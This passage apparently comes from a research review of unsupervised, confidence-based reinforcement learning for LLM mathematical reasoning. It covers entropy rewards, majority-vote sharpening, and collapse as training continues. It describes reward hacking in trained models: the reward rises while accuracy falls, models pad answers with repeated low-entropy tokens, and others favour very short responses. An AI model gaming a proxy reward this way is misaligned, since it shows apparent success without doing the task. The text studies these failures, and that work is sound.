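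Training that raises entropy can also improve accuracy, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the entropy explanation. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which a training term that raises entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 result by 25% to 27%. If training in either direction helps, the link between low entropy and correctness can't be the only reason for the gains. However, Agarwal and colleagues note that training only to raise entropy eventually makes a model collapse.

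The gains could also occur because the model has already seen the benchmark problems. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) addresses this possibility with a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text that excluded test problems. Further training on one unlabelled problem still improved results substantially, so the gains do not require leaked test problems.

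### How confidence rewards amplify a first preference

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain both the early gains and the later failures. They argue that all rewards based on a model's own confidence or consistency sharpen its initial distribution, whether or not the model's preferred answer is right.

Their main example is a majority-vote reward. The model answers a problem several times, and each response that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model, which discourages large changes. The best solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the majority answer has a share p, its new share is

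p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. The table starts with three possible answers and assumes that every update reaches its optimum.

| Updates | Majority answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 0.57 |
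| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0.30 |

Accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right and falls from 35% to 4% if the second answer is right, but entropy falls by the same amount in both cases.

At best, this kind of sharpening makes a single sampled answer as accurate as a majority vote over the original model's answers. It therefore improves accuracy on a set of problems only if the majority answer is right often enough.

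He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the majority never changes and every update increases its share. The second condition is too weak as stated, because a share can keep rising and still level off below 1. The theorem also says that the gap to 1 shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update, which requires each update to reach its optimum. Real training takes one gradient step at a time, and each step moves only part of the way to that optimum.

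In the limit, the model always produces the majority answer, but the responses that lead to it keep their relative probabilities. Answer entropy therefore goes to zero, while token entropy can stay above zero because many responses can still lead to the same answer.

He and colleagues extend the argument to other rewards, including those based on token entropy. Their analysis also covers the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which lowers semantic entropy by rewarding answers that share their meaning with many other samples.

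### Rise and fall under five rewards

To test the theory, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With the majority-vote reward, accuracy on three sets of competition problems at first matched or exceeded the accuracy from training with the correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising.

They compared this reward with four others, and each had its own way of failing:

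- **Majority vote and self-certainty** declined most slowly and did not collapse during the first pass over the data.
- **The probability of the whole response** favoured very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product.
- **Average token entropy and average log-probability** led to repetitive text. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.30 nats, adding 300 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats lowers the average to 0.08 without changing the solution.

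He et al. also varied the temperature, the batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of samples. Almost every setting ended in decline. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes over the problems.

These results show why the correlation between entropy and accuracy can be useful for a while but breaks down when a model is trained to lower its entropy. Cross-entropy training creates the correlation by penalising confident errors, whereas training with a confidence reward favours a confident wrong answer as much as an equally confident right one.

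Sharpening alone can preserve the ranking of answers by entropy, as in the earlier example of overconfidence after post-training, so a new entropy cut-off would still work. Repetition can destroy that ranking because it lowers entropy for reasons unrelated to the answer.

A reward based on checking the answer can avoid this problem. He and colleagues tried one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Models rewarded through checks of their own solutions became more accurate than models trained with an entropy-based reward. The accuracy of these rewards dropped at around 200 updates but then recovered, while the models kept improving. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so this method also depends on what the model can already do.

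#### Collapse as a test of the starting model

How soon a model collapses is some indication of how reliable its initial confidence was. Under the majority-vote reward, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 updates, while a supervised fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by about 200 updates, but a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 remained stable throughout.

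The base models started with higher entropy. High initial entropy may therefore leave room for early gains without making them last.

He and colleagues propose using the number of updates before collapse to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, a later collapse predicted a larger gain from training with correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the reward falls below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires the correct answers.

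### What changes on a single problem

Averages over thousands of problems don't show whether training corrects errors or just makes the model more certain. He et al. therefore trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 passes, with average log-probability as the reward.

Only three of the 25 runs changed whether the model's top-choice answer was right. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more certain of an answer that stayed right or wrong. The result depended mostly on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that corrected an error, that sample was usually correct even though the top-choice answer was wrong at first.

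Training on wrongly answered problems could still improve answers to new ones. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained a copy of the model on each. All six copies learned to correctly answer two other problems that the original model had got wrong.

This is weaker evidence of general improvement than it seems, because the two test problems were the same two whose answers had changed from wrong to right in the 25 runs. The model's most confident samples on them were already mostly correct, so a general increase in sharpness alone could have changed its answers. Results on randomly chosen test problems would be more informative.

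He and colleagues found a similar result in a larger test. They trained the model on 32 problems for which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers, but its scores on two sets of competition problems improved. One possible reason is better formatting, since a model can learn to present its answer properly from a problem it gets wrong.

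### Why more problems can cause collapse

He and colleagues ran 600 updates with the majority-vote reward on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more, although more training data usually makes a model more reliable. They suggest that a model can become certain about a few problems through small, local changes, while training on many problems changes its behaviour everywhere. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice as high with 512.

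The sharpening theorem can't explain this, because it treats each problem separately. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. In Ding's mathematical model, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The logit for plus is the sum of a problem-specific parameter and λ times a shared parameter, where λ sets how strongly the problems affect one another.

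With a majority vote over three samples, the average push on a problem's logit is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of plus. The push is always towards the answer the model already prefers. It is strongest when that answer has a probability of 79%, and it fades as the model approaches certainty.

Suppose plus has a probability of 62% on half the problems and minus has a probability of 62% on the other half. The two halves' pushes on the shared parameter are 0.058 and −0.058, which cancel. If chance then raises every logit by 0.1, the pushes become 0.067 and −0.047, so the shared parameter moves further towards plus and the imbalance grows. If the 62% probabilities were instead well above 79%, the same shift would weaken the push towards plus and strengthen the one towards minus, and the imbalance would shrink.

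Collapse therefore depends on a race. Each problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up, while the shared parameter changes with every problem. With more problems, each one takes longer to become certain, so a shared imbalance has more time to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

2.6 / (λ² ln(F_max / F_start))

where F_max is the strongest possible push, 0.096, and F_start is the initial one. With λ = 0.1 and initial probabilities of 62%, the formula gives about 510 problems. Ding's simulations put the number at about 536.

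In the simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of problems. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed close to that level. Above it, the model eventually gave every problem the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while the majority-vote reward approached 1. By then, the model assigned as much probability to its wrong answers as to its right ones. Collapse never occurred when the preferred answer to every problem started above 79%.

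The mathematical model explains only the fall in accuracy, because it leaves out whatever makes accuracy rise at first. Ding also tested the model on a small transformer that compared the sums of two groups of digits. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse in every run, and restoring it brought collapse back. The untrained kernel measures how strongly the problems affect one another before reinforcement learning. Forecasts based on it were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, but they helped rank the runs by risk.

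Ding then added a reward for answering plus and minus equally often across the training problems. This stopped the transformer from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The transformer became confident in a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the sums.
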